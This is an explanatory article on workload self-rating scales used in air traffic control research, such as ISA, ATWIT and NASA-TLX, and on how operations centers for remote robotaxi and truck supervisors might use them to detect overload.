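# Workload self-ratings for air traffic controllers and their use with robot supervisors

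## What workload ratings are and why a robot operations center might use them

A workload rating is a number on a short fixed scale that a person gives for how hard they are working. Air traffic researchers have collected these ratings from controllers since the 1980s, mostly in simulators. Usually, a light on the console comes on every minute or two and the controller presses a button to give a rating. Companies that run driverless cars and trucks now employ people who advise the vehicles remotely, and these companies have reason to want to know when an adviser has too much to do.

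One such operator might answer requests for help from a fleet of robots. Each request takes her about 40 seconds, so she can handle 90 an hour, and on an ordinary afternoon 50 an hour arrive. If a citywide problem raises that to 120 an hour, five robots will be waiting after ten minutes and fifteen after half an hour. She might then start approving the robots' proposals at a glance instead of checking a second camera first, as she did earlier. Someone in the center has to notice this before she approves a bad proposal.

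Those numbers are invented, but the robotaxi company Waymo went through something similar in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to the congestion, and the company paused its service in the area. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, calling it an "operational management failure" and not, as far as he could tell, a software failure in the cars.

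Waymo did not report how hard its staff were working that day. We can't infer this from the backlog alone, because people can work at a comfortable pace while a queue grows or be close to their limit with no queue.

### The controller and the robot supervisor

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft moving and a safe distance apart. Each controller, or small team, is responsible for one sector, a block of airspace with set sides, floor and ceiling. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) glossary, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Control Sector*, lists workload alongside traffic flows and altitude bands as a basis for drawing sectors. In en route control, which handles aircraft between airports, the person at the radar position talks to the pilots and uses radar to separate the aircraft. A second or third person may join the sector. The FAA text in PointSixtyFive's *En Route or Oceanic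 Sector Team Position Responsibilities* says the tasks stay the same however many people share them.

A robot supervisor watches or assists one or more robots or automated vehicles, usually remotely. Some supervisors monitor the machines and decide for themselves when something needs attention. Others give advice when a machine sends a request. *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this second job, remote assistance, from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time and has to attend continuously.

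Most of the American companies say their staff give advice. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven of them. Aurora, a trucking company, replied that its specialists can make suggestions to a truck but cannot drive it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo told the senator that its agents do not watch particular cars. Each request goes to an available agent with the right certification, who typically spends seconds on it and then returns to a general pool. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only on request. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and, as a last resort, may drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

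German law goes further in protecting the operator from time pressure. As Schrank and colleagues explain, a vehicle there must bring itself to a safe stop before the human "Technical Supervisor" steps in, and none of the supervisor's tasks may be time-critical. In theory, a supervisor who falls behind therefore causes delays rather than danger, although she can still authorize a vehicle to do the wrong thing.

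It is hard for outsiders to judge how much work this creates. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. But the workload depends on how often the vehicles request help, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose this.

A workload scale that works for air traffic controllers may not work for robot supervisors. A controller follows the same aircraft across her sector and builds up what controllers call "the picture" of the traffic, but a Waymo agent sees an unfamiliar street scene, answers a question about it and leaves.

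### Taskload, workload and performance

Taskload is the demands placed on a person, meaning the number of aircraft or robots she handles and the requests that come from them. Workload is the effort and strain she experiences in meeting those demands. Performance is how well she does the job.

Suppose two operators each receive eight requests of the same kinds in ten minutes, and both answer all eight correctly. Maria has done the job for three years and rates her workload as low. Tom is in his second month, near the end of a night shift, and rates his as high. They have the same taskload and performance but different workloads. A center that tracked only requests and mistakes would treat them alike, although Tom has little capacity left for a ninth request.

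Real controllers differ in this way, even experienced ones. Stein (1985), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload*, tested ten controllers with between 4 and 18 years in the job and found that their ratings varied considerably at the same level of traffic activity. He advised supervisors to adjust any automatic prediction of workload for what they knew about the individual controller.

Performance can hold steady while workload climbs because people change how they work. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a review of human factors in air traffic control, reports that as traffic builds up, controllers spend less time on each aircraft and drop peripheral tasks. They also increase the spacing between aircraft, keep aircraft out of the sector, or ask a colleague to take over some of the work. Errors may follow once these options run out. Some of these changes also lower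 the taskload itself. For example, putting arrivals into a holding pattern makes the controller's next few minutes easier. A robot supervisor can similarly leave many robots waiting or look less closely at each one. Her employer should be concerned about the second option.

The terms "workload" and "taskload" are used loosely in the original literature. Stein and the National Research Council both note that workload has no agreed definition. Engineers working on FAA automation in the 1980s used "sector workload" to mean what Stein called taskload. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), the best-known questionnaire in the field, measures workload rather than taskload, despite its name.

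Workload is also different from situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what will happen next. In an example from Schrank and colleagues' simulator, a vehicle has stopped in front of a puddle that reflects the buildings along the street. The operator has to see the puddle and the buildings, understand that the shapes in the water are reflections, and conclude that the road ahead is clear. She does this through cameras and a data link, either of which can distort or delay what she sees. Less work does not guarantee better awareness. Automatic updating of aircraft arrival times spares controllers effort, but the National Research Council describes a worry that they remember the times less well when they have not entered them by hand.

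The mistake air traffic researchers most want to predict is the operational error, in which a controller allows less than the required separation between aircraft, or between an aircraft and an obstruction. In en route airspace, the required separation is commonly five miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The FAA's formal definition (2002) attributes the event to "an element of the air traffic system" and also covers some uses of closed runways. The definition is fairly clear, so investigators can count errors and compare them with other records.

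Robot supervision has no equally settled line, though errors do occur. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote operator gave the car incorrect information. The account includes no information on whether the operator was busy or tired.

She might even have been bored. Underload means having so little to do that attention and readiness decline. The National Research Council treats it as a hazard in its own right, citing Canadian and American analyses that found many controller errors happened in light or uncomplicated traffic. A low workload rating is therefore not always a good sign, especially when the person's job is mainly to watch.

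### Ratings during the work and after it

Researchers collect workload ratings during the work or after it. With Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), people rate their workload at intervals while they work by pressing one of five buttons. Stein's Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) works the same way but originally had ten buttons. NASA-TLX is usually completed afterwards. According to the reference page *NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX)*, controllers rate six aspects of a finished exercise, and the researcher combines the ratings into a single index.

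The timing of a rating determines what an operations center can use it for. Suppose an operator works from 6:00 a.m. to 2:00 p.m. and is badly overloaded from 9:40 to 10:05. A questionnaire at the end of her shift reaches her manager about four hours too late to help. It may also obscure the episode, because she has to give one answer for all eight hours. The manager can use that answer to change next week's staffing, but to take work away from her at 9:45, he needs a rating from that time. Shorter questionnaires every hour would reduce this delay but not eliminate it.

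Workload ratings given during a task seem to measure at least partly the same thing as ratings given afterward. In *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload*, Tattersall and Foord (1996) had people follow a moving square with a joystick while giving ISA ratings, and found that those ratings correlated significantly with the ones the same people gave at the end. This was a simple laboratory task, very different from control room work, but it suggests that the main benefit of asking during the task instead of afterward is getting the rating sooner. The drawback is that asking interrupts the work.

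Simulator staff already have the kind of live workload display that a robot operations center would want. The reference page *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* describes a normal installation in which eight keypads feed one computer, which shows the exercise supervisor a running chart of the ratings from each position. Much the same equipment would work for a shift manager in an operations center, but whether the manager should act on the ratings is a separate question.

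### Where the ratings came from

Nobody designed these ratings as an alarm. In the early 1980s the FAA was planning to automate much of en route control, and one of the proposed tools would calculate how busy a sector was going to be. Its inputs were the number of aircraft, how often they came too close to each other, how tightly they clustered, and the control actions planned for them. Supervisors would use the result to decide on staffing and on how to divide the airspace. Engineers called the tool a "workload probe". (In most workload research, and in what follows, a probe is something else: a short question put to someone during the task, such as a request to rate current workload.)

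Stein's job was to find out whether such a calculation could work. In the study that introduced ATWIT, he checked it against controllers' own ratings of their workload. His volunteers, all from one en route center, worked a series of hour-long simulations and pressed a button once a minute to give a rating. The calculation was meant for the control room, and if it had worked perfectly, controllers would not have needed to rate their workload on shift.

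ISA came from the Air Traffic Control Evaluation Unit at Hurn airport in Bournemouth, United Kingdom, where staff had compared it with NASA-TLX by 1989. Other British organizations adopted it, as did EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, and aviation bodies in France and the Netherlands. ISA is also mainly a simulator method. Its reference page recommends it for laboratory and simulation studies, and accepts it in live operations only if a human decides when to ask for a rating, takes responsibility for avoiding distraction and can keep the operation safe.

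In his simulator work, Stein recorded data under arbitrary code numbers so that nobody could trace a rating to a controller, and he thought this encouraged accurate answers to his questionnaires and interviews. An operations center can't offer this anonymity on a live shift, because it has to know who is overloaded before it can relieve that person. An overloaded person knows that a high rating may get her taken off the job in front of her colleagues, and she may also learn that it brings a break.

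Some robot companies already use parts of this idea. According to its letter to Markey, Zoox tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are and, if needed, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers sessions to another center. This is close to an alarm on taskload, and it would not distinguish Maria from Tom. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, immediately takes people off active support if they report being too fatigued to continue or if a manager judges that they are. This does depend on the individual, but it concerns fatigue, and someone has to report or notice it. Waymo mentions a wellness program that assesses "cognitive overload" but doesn't explain how. None of the seven companies described asking operators to rate their workload at intervals during a shift.

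A center that added such ratings would need a trigger, which is a rule for turning them into an alarm or an action. The action could be load-shedding, which delays, automates or reassigns some of an operator's work, or relief, in which another person takes over the position. Whether to build any of this depends on whether workload ratings give warning of errors early and often enough to be useful and, if so, whether a center could let them trigger load-shedding or relief without disrupting the work or teaching operators to give inaccurate ratings.

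## Choosing a scale

A center that asks operators to rate their workload during a shift has to tell them what the numbers mean, or one operator's 4 may be another's 7. ISA and ATWIT both attach descriptions to their buttons. ISA's mostly describe spare capacity, while ATWIT's describe mistakes and unfinished tasks, so a manager can draw different conclusions from a high rating on each.

### ISA and ATWIT

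Each of ISA's five levels has a label, an amount of spare capacity and a short description. The reference page *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* gives them roughly as follows:

| Level | Label | Spare capacity | What the work is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low | Very much | Nothing to do; rather boring |
| 2 | Low | Ample | More than enough time for everything; active less than half the time |
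| 3 | Fair | Some | Busy but stimulating; could continue like this indefinitely |
| 4 | High | Very little | Non-essential tasks suffer; could not keep this up for long |
| 5 | Very high | None | Behind on tasks and losing the full picture |

The top level was originally labeled "Overload" and the middle one "Moderate". EUROCONTROL's simulation center at Brétigny switched to the short labels above because many of the controllers it tested were not native English speakers. *Power law model for subjective mental workload* (Fürstenau and Radüntz, 2021) uses another version, which calls level 3 a "comfortable busy pace". According to the reference page, "Fair" and "Low", the levels people choose most often, are hard to define. Operators should therefore learn the full descriptions and not just the labels.

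Stein's original ATWIT has ten buttons in four groups. Buttons 1 and 2 mean that the controller can do everything easily. Buttons 3 to 5 mean moderate workload, with a chance of error that is low but rising. Buttons 6 to 8 mean relatively high workload and some chance of mistakes. Buttons 9 and 10 mean that the controller will probably have to leave some tasks unfinished. Stein instructed controllers to count all their mental and physical effort, including planning and keeping a mental picture of the traffic, and assured them that a high rating did not detract from their professionalism.

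An ISA rating can't be converted to an ATWIT rating by doubling it. Suppose a controller with 14 aircraft in her sector is keeping them safely apart and knows where each one is going, but for several minutes she has not marked her flight strips, the paper slips that record each aircraft's instructions. On ISA this is a 4, because a less important task is suffering and she still has the picture. On ATWIT it could be a 9, because she has left a task unfinished. Stein described his own hardest scenarios similarly, saying that the controller could only just maintain the picture and would probably leave the strips incomplete. Another controller might press 7 on ATWIT in the same situation because she considers only the risk of a mistake and doesn't think of the strips as a real task.

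ISA also separates having nothing to do (1) from light work (2), while a controller in either state could press 1 on ATWIT. This favors ISA for people who mostly watch machines, since their managers need to know about boredom as well as overload. ISA's levels 3 and 4 differ in how long the person could continue, which helps a manager decide when to send relief. ATWIT's descriptions don't mention endurance.

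In ATWIT's favor, a manager cares about mistakes, and ATWIT asks about them directly. But an overloaded operator may be a poor judge of her own chance of error, and on a live shift a high rating amounts to telling her employer that she may be making mistakes. The ratings in Stein's simulator did at least correspond to something other people could see. Two observers, both controllers themselves, sat beside each participant and rated how hard he was working over each 15 minutes. Their ratings correlated at .86 with the participants' own. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

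Either scale needs some rewriting for robot supervisors. An adviser who sees one street scene at a time has no "full picture" to lose, so level 5 on ISA might instead refer to losing track of which requests are waiting. The center should also specify which tasks are non-essential. If operators decide for themselves, some may treat the second camera check as non-essential.

### Seven levels or ten

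Some researchers have used ATWIT with seven buttons instead of ten, partly so that all the scales in an experiment would have the same number of points. Fincannon and Ahlstrom (2014), in *Scale Size of the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT)*, asked whether this made the ratings worse. They searched 497 papers and kept 15 studies that compared ratings with the number of aircraft the controller was handling. Ten used the ten-point scale and five used the seven-point scale.

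The mean correlation between rating and aircraft count was .847 on the ten-point scale and .733 on the seven-point scale, a statistically significant difference. Aircraft count can therefore account for about 72% of the variation in ratings on the ten-point scale and 54% on the seven-point scale (the squares of the correlations). Fincannon and Ahlstrom reasoned that random error weakens correlations, so the scale with the stronger correlation is probably more reliable. They recommended the ten-point scale unless a researcher has a clear reason to use another.

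This is weak evidence that three extra buttons help. The seven-point versions also dropped ATWIT's verbal descriptions and labelled only the low and high ends, which could explain the whole difference. The studies also varied in weather, emergencies and whether controllers answered on a keypad or a touch screen, and the analysis did not adjust for any of this. A study that runs from very light to very heavy traffic will also tend to find a stronger correlation than one in which traffic barely changes, whatever scale it uses.

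The number of studies is also small. Four of the five seven-point studies had 16 participants each, and three of those four came from the same team, so those three may have shared participants. Three ten-point studies with correlations of about .94 to .95 raise the average for that scale. Without them, it falls to about .79, below the highest seven-point result (.80).

The entry for Stein's own study also doesn't match Stein's report. Fincannon and Ahlstrom list 12 participants and a correlation of .899, but the report describes ten controllers, and its plot of hourly averages gives .837. Correcting the entry would barely change the mean.

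A more basic problem is that aircraft count measures taskload, which a computer can record without asking anyone. A scale that was good at detecting differences between people with the same taskload, like Maria and Tom, would correlate less with aircraft count, so it would do worse on Fincannon and Ahlstrom's test.

Their better argument for a longer scale is that controllers tend to use only the low and middle levels. Fincannon and Ahlstrom attribute this to the participants being experts used to heavy traffic. If controllers rarely go above the middle, a ten-point scale leaves them about five or six levels, a seven-point scale about four, and ISA about three. With only three levels, a researcher comparing two display designs in ordinary traffic could easily miss a small difference.

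Fine distinctions at the low end matter less for an alarm. It mainly has to separate operators who are busy but coping from those who can't cope for much longer, and ISA separates them between 3 and 4. But if operators are as reluctant as controllers to use the upper levels, a center that waits for a 5 may act too late.

### NASA-TLX

NASA-TLX takes longer to answer but gives more detail. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* draws on 16 experiments in which people rated ten factors related to workload. The tasks ranged from simple laboratory exercises to aircraft simulation, and some involved supervisory control, in which a person oversees an automatic system.

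The finished questionnaire has six subscales:

- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding and searching the task required
- physical demand: how much physical activity it required
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt
- performance: how successful she thinks she was
- effort: how hard she had to work to reach that performance
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt

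The full procedure has two parts. In one, the person sees the six subscale names in 15 pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. A subscale's weight is the number of times she picks it, from 0 to 5. In the other part, she rates each subscale from 0 to 100. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results and divides by 15, the sum of the weights.

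Here is an invented example for an operator who has just finished a busy hour answering requests from robots:

| Subscale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total** | **310** | **15** | **990** |

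Her weighted score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take a plain average, which they call the raw score. Hers is 310 ÷ 6 = 51.7. The weighted score is higher because she gave the most weight to the items she rated highest, and because the raw score includes physical demand, which hardly matters in a desk job. An operator who rated physical demand at 10 and everything else at 100 would have a raw score of only 85.

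The performance subscale causes trouble because a low number means good performance. It is scored this way so that a high number on any subscale adds to the workload score. Someone who performed nearly perfectly should mark 10. If she marks 90 by mistake, her raw score rises by 13 points, and her weighted score, using the weights above, rises by 11. The words "good" and "poor" should be visible at the two ends of the scale every time it is used.

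*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) used NASA-TLX to measure the workload of filling in NASA-TLX. Volunteers did a short chart-reading task, rated it with one of three versions of the questionnaire, and then rated the questionnaire. The seven people who used the full procedure averaged 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without. Ten others gave only the ratings and averaged 50. The two groups evidently found the task about equally hard, but comparing the first group's weighted score with the second group's raw score would show a gap of 15 points.

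The full version took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the short one, and people found it more frustrating (70 versus 40). Only 20 people finished the study, so these figures are rough. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo still favor the full version because the weights show what made the task hard for each person, and people need to give them only once for each type of task. In the guide to its iOS app, NASA says that weights also reduce some of the variability in scoring.

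The weights are also open to doubt. *Weight watchers*, a paper on the weighting method, notes that the pairs give people no direct way to call two subscales equally important. If someone's choices are consistent, her weights must be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Her top subscale then gets a third of the total weight and her bottom one gets none, even if she thought they were close in importance. Weights also complicate comparisons between people. A second operator could give the same six ratings as the one above but, with weights of 1, 0, 2, 5, 3 and 4, score 53 instead of 66.

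Experiments haven't settled whether the raw or the weighted score is better. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo quote Hart's review of 29 studies that compared them, in which the raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes the same. For a center that uses the questionnaire often, the raw score is probably the better choice because it is quicker. The center should also keep the six separate ratings, because a 51.7 that comes from time pressure needs a different remedy from one that comes from frustration with the software.

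### How far to trust NASA-TLX

The popularity of NASA-TLX is poor evidence of its quality. Joost de Winter traced the questionnaire's spread in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014). He found no sign that researchers had improved it over time, and concluded that it became dominant largely because it was already popular.

*NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database for research on people and robots, checks the scale's original 1986 publication against a list of standard tests. That publication reported a test of validity (whether the scale measures what it should), but it did not report a reliability figure or test whether the six subscales reflect one underlying quantity or several. Later work has filled some of these gaps, but researchers still use a single total partly by convention.

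Another doubt, raised by Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025) in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, is that NASA-TLX leaves out tasks that are new to automated driving. They wrote a 19-question replacement for use in cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. It adds subscales for safety concerns, contextual stress and interaction with the vehicle. Twenty-five students spent 15 minutes in a driving simulator, alternating between automated and manual driving, and then filled in both questionnaires.

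The totals correlated at .6, so the two questionnaires overlap but are far from interchangeable. The two subscales for time pressure have nearly the same name but showed almost no correlation with each other, and the same was true of the two subscales for the person's own performance. We can't tell from this which questionnaire is better, because the researchers compared them with each other and not with how well the students took over the car. The extra topics are still worth considering for robot supervisors, who may worry about a vehicle's safety while doing very little.

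### SWAT and the Bedford scale

In the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT), a person rates her time load, mental effort and emotional stress, each at one of three levels. A scaling procedure based on her own judgments converts each of the 27 possible combinations into a single score. The separate ratings are meant to show whether she is short of time or under stress, but according to the reference page *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)*, people find the three hard to separate, and under strain all three tend to rise together. A EUROCONTROL comparison found that SWAT disturbed controllers more than ISA did. When researchers tried it after an exercise instead, it could not distinguish heavy strain from light. The page does not recommend SWAT for routine use.

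The Bedford scale comes from aviation and has ten points. The rater first answers a short series of yes-or-no questions. Could she complete the task? If so, was the workload tolerable? If so, was it satisfactory without reduction? Her answers lead to a small group of ratings, and she chooses among them mainly by how much capacity she had left for additional tasks. A robot operator could use the scale just after a difficult request to say whether she could have handled another one at the same time. It suits a task with a clear end better than a continuous stream of work.

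### Whether the steps are equal

Averaging ISA ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The scale's descriptions don't support this assumption, since the first step is from boredom to light work and the second is from neglecting minor tasks to losing track of the situation.

Fürstenau and Radüntz compared ISA ratings with how often controllers spoke on the radio. Their 21 participants, mostly approach controllers, worked eight simulated scenarios with 25 to 55 aircraft an hour. In half of the scenarios, a pilot reported a sick passenger and asked for priority. Participants gave an ISA rating every five minutes while the simulator logged their radio calls.

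The researchers borrowed an idea from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Perceived brightness, for example, grows roughly as the light's intensity raised to some fixed power. They fitted a similar power law to workload, after rescaling both measures to allow for their upper limits. ISA stops at 5, and they estimated that a controller can make at most about 400 calls an hour, since each exchange takes around nine seconds. With *I* for the average rating and *R* for calls per hour, the curve for the scenarios without a sick passenger is:

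I / (5 − I) = ¼ × [(400 + R) / (400 − R)]^0.79

On this curve, an average rating of 2 corresponds to about 220 radio calls an hour, a 3 to about 325 and a 4 to about 375, though the figure for 4 is extrapolated because no scenario's average reached it. Measured in radio calls, the steps on ISA are unequal and get smaller higher up the scale, with a difference of about 105 calls an hour between 2 and 3 but only about 50 between 3 and 4.

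The steps between ISA levels look nearly equal when ratings are compared with traffic instead of call rate. Without the sick passenger, the average ratings at 25, 35, 45 and 55 aircraft an hour were 1.92, 2.45, 2.88 and 3.37, a rise of about half a level for every ten aircraft. The call rate flattens out in heavy traffic because there is little time left to talk, and this produces much of the bend in the curve of ratings against call rate. Fürstenau and Radüntz caution that ISA's levels may not be evenly spaced, but their model assumes they are, so it can't reveal the true spacing. Each of their curves also rests on only four group averages.

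The individual results are more useful to a manager. At 55 aircraft an hour without the sick passenger, one participant's ratings averaged 2.25 and another's 4.67. The sick passenger also raised the average rating in heavy traffic, even though controllers made slightly fewer radio calls, so the ratings reflected work that a count of calls would have missed.

A center should be wary of averaging ISA ratings over time, because ratings of 1, 1, 5, 5 have the same average as 3, 3, 3, 3. Counting the minutes an operator spends at 4 or above distinguishes these cases, and it assumes only that a 4 is worse than a 3.

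### What the ratings measure

It isn't clear that workload is a single thing that these scales can measure. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, explain that if it were, different measures of it should agree. When a task gets harder, a person's ratings should rise, her heart and brain signals should change in a consistent direction, and she should respond more slowly to a second task. Often this doesn't happen. In one study the paper cites, ratings and readings from five physiological sensors were largely independent of each other.

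Competing definitions of workload add to the doubt. Hart and Staveland treat it as the burden on a person of reaching a certain level of performance. Others treat it as the share of a person's mental capacity that the task uses. An operator who watches a silent screen all night may use little of her capacity and still find the shift exhausting, so her workload could be high by the first definition and low by the second.

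Poor measurement is one explanation for the disagreement. Sensors pick up movement and emotion as well as mental effort, and people misremember a long task or interpret the questions differently. Matthews and colleagues accept that these problems explain some of the disagreement but doubt that they explain all of it.

The pragmatic reply is that a scale doesn't need to measure a real quantity as long as it predicts something people care about. Matthews and colleagues compare such a scale to a quality-of-life questionnaire that asks about health, friends and job satisfaction. The total doesn't correspond to any single thing, but it might still predict who is at risk of suicide. On this view, a NASA-TLX score is just a record of how someone filled in the form, and should be judged by whether it helps to forecast errors or other outcomes. Critics object that this confuses what researchers are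 measuring with how they measure it, and one has called it an "ethical cop-out".

The other approach is to keep looking for something real that the ratings measure. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a rating may be a person's judgment of how she is coping, influenced by her goals and feelings. A worker might see moderate workload as doing her duty, low workload as slacking and high workload as exploitation. In a driving simulator experiment they cite, people reported less effort when the lanes were wider, although they also drove much faster. If ratings work like this, an operator's answer will depend partly on what she thinks a good employee would say.

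Ratings and performance can also diverge when a task is limited by the information available. *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload* (Vogl, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes such tasks from those limited by a person's mental resources. For example, trying harder does not sharpen a blurry letter on an eye chart. Similarly, a robot operator with a bad camera image may make a mistake at low workload, and no workload scale would have predicted it.

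The pragmatic reply is mostly right for a robot operations center, because a manager who gets a reliable warning doesn't need a theory of workload. But Matthews and colleagues point out, in discussing thresholds, that a good theory, unlike a bare correlation, lets a result carry over to new tasks. A center that takes the pragmatic view therefore has to test the scale on its own operators.

### Matching scales to purposes

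| Purpose | Scale | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting overload during a shift | ISA | Teach the full descriptions; count time at 4 or above instead of averaging |
| Detecting small differences in a simulator | Ten-point ATWIT | Keep Stein's descriptions; don't convert the results to ISA levels |
| Comparing software, procedures or types of shift | NASA-TLX, raw score | Ask soon after the work; never mix raw and weighted scores |
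| Finding out what made the work hard | NASA-TLX, separate subscales | Add the 15 pairs once per type of task if personal priorities matter |
| Asking whether someone could have taken on more | Bedford | Use after a task with a clear end |
| Studying people who wait to take over from automation | NASA-TLX with AV-TLX | Treat AV-TLX as experimental; adapt its driving questions |
| Comparing results with older SWAT studies | SWAT | Use only for this; avoid it on live shifts |

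## Collecting ratings without disturbing the work

An operator who stops to rate her workload takes a few seconds away from her job. Experiments have found different amounts of harm from this, and the result seems to depend on the kind of work and on how researchers measured the harm. A center can limit the harm by how it trains operators, times the prompts and handles unanswered ones.

### From briefing to record

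The first step is to brief the operators. The guide *Instantaneous self-assessment of workload technique (ISA)* advises explaining each level of the scale with an example situation. In *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) had 16 American controllers use the ten-point ATWIT. They told the controllers that a rating should describe the present moment and that workload is not the same as the amount of traffic. An operator who hasn't heard the second point may rate her workload by counting the robots waiting for her.

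The briefing should also tell operators what to do when a prompt arrives during a task. Stein told his controllers to press a button as soon as possible. On a live shift, it is safer to tell operators to finish anything urgent first. Everyone needs the same instruction. Otherwise, differences in response delay (the time between the prompt and the rating) may only reflect what people were told.

Stein's controllers worked at least four one-hour training runs before he collected any data, and Willems and Truitt gave theirs four 40-minute practice runs. Stein reports that some reluctance to use the buttons wore off during training, and that controllers found rating easier as they went on.

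The prompt has to be easy to notice. In ISA a light flashes on the keypad, and EUROCONTROL's version added a second light that could be placed beside the radar screen. Stein made a clock on the radar display blink, while Willems and Truitt played a tone. According to *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, controllers already face so many signals that one more light makes little difference. A robot operator's prompt should still look and sound different from a robot's request for help, or the operator will waste time working out which it is.

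Controllers should be able to answer with a single quick press. Stein's equipment registered a press only if the controller held the button down for 1.5 seconds. Nine of his controllers later rated how much the response box had added to their workload. The median was 6 out of 10, but the ratings varied widely. Willems and Truitt used a touch screen and asked for ratings one-fifth as often. Their controllers rated its interference with their work below 4 out of 10 on average, though higher in heavy traffic and when they were controlling aircraft instead of just watching them. The two questions differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

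Both EUROCONTROL's system and that of Willems and Truitt stop waiting for an answer after 20 seconds. The computer should store the time of every prompt, along with either the rating and response delay or a note that nobody answered. The original British ISA equipment could not show ratings as they arrived, so EUROCONTROL redesigned it to add a live display.

### How often to ask

Most ISA studies collect ratings every two minutes. Stein collected them every minute, and Willems and Truitt every five. In test flights of its prototype airliners, Airbus asked pilots for a rating about every three minutes, or whenever their tasks changed significantly.

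Prompts spaced further apart can miss a short burst of work. If a burst is shorter than the gap between prompts and is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance that a prompt falls within it is the burst's length divided by the gap. The table shows this chance for a 90-second overload. Its last column gives the share of working time within 20 seconds after a prompt, roughly the time that answering could disturb.

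| Interval | Prompts per hour | Chance of a prompt during a 90-second overload | Time within 20 seconds after a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 100% | 33% |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 75% | 17% |
| 3 minutes | 20 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 30% | 7% |

A simulator study comparing two displays may need to detect 90-second bursts of high workload. Detecting them is less useful in an operations center, because a burst will usually be over before anyone can help. Prompts every five minutes would still fall at least five times within a 25-minute overload, like the one from 9:40 to 10:05 in the earlier example. Five minutes is therefore a reasonable starting interval for a center, and operators would give 12 ratings an hour instead of 30.

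### Whether asking makes people perform worse

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Tattersall and Foord's joystick experiment, *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload*. The researchers made the task harder by speeding up the moving square, and they recorded heart rate and tracking error. They calculated tracking error as the root-mean-square distance between the square and the person's tracker (the square root of the average squared distance), which gives large misses extra weight.

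ISA ratings correlated significantly with the ratings given at the end, with tracking error and with heart rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies), though not with heart rate itself. But people tracked the square less accurately during the 20-second periods in which they gave their ratings, whether they spoke the rating or pressed a key. Tattersall and Foord concluded that ISA is of limited use compared with less intrusive measures.

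Two other studies were more favorable to ISA. As *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* summarizes them, Jordan concluded in 1994 that giving ratings during the task was not intrusive, and EUROCONTROL's Report 275, from 1995, used TRACON/Pro, a computer model of air traffic control, to compare controllers' performance with no ratings, spoken ratings and keypad ratings. Only keypad ratings lowered performance significantly, and the effect was small. The result was the same whether controllers directed the aircraft by keyboard or by voice.

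One likely reason for the conflict is that tracking requires constant attention. Someone who looks away from a moving square immediately falls behind it, while a controller often has a few seconds between decisions and can choose when to answer.

The studies may also have differed in how easily they could detect harm. Tattersall and Foord measured performance while people were answering. Report 275 used an overall score from the simulation, which dilutes brief lapses. With a prompt every two minutes, the 20-second answering periods make up a sixth of the time, so a 12% drop in performance during them would lower the overall average by only 2%. A study could easily miss a change that small and report no intrusion.

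It is harder to explain why speaking was harmless in Report 275 but harmful in the joystick experiment. *Workload Alerts* (Maior, Wilson and Sharples, 2018) describes a theory that people handle verbal and spatial information separately, so a spoken answer should interfere little with a spatial task. That fits Report 275 but not the joystick experiment. Busy hands alone can't explain the trouble with keypad ratings in Report 275, because those ratings also hurt controllers who directed aircraft by voice. Perhaps the controllers had to look away from the traffic to find the right key.

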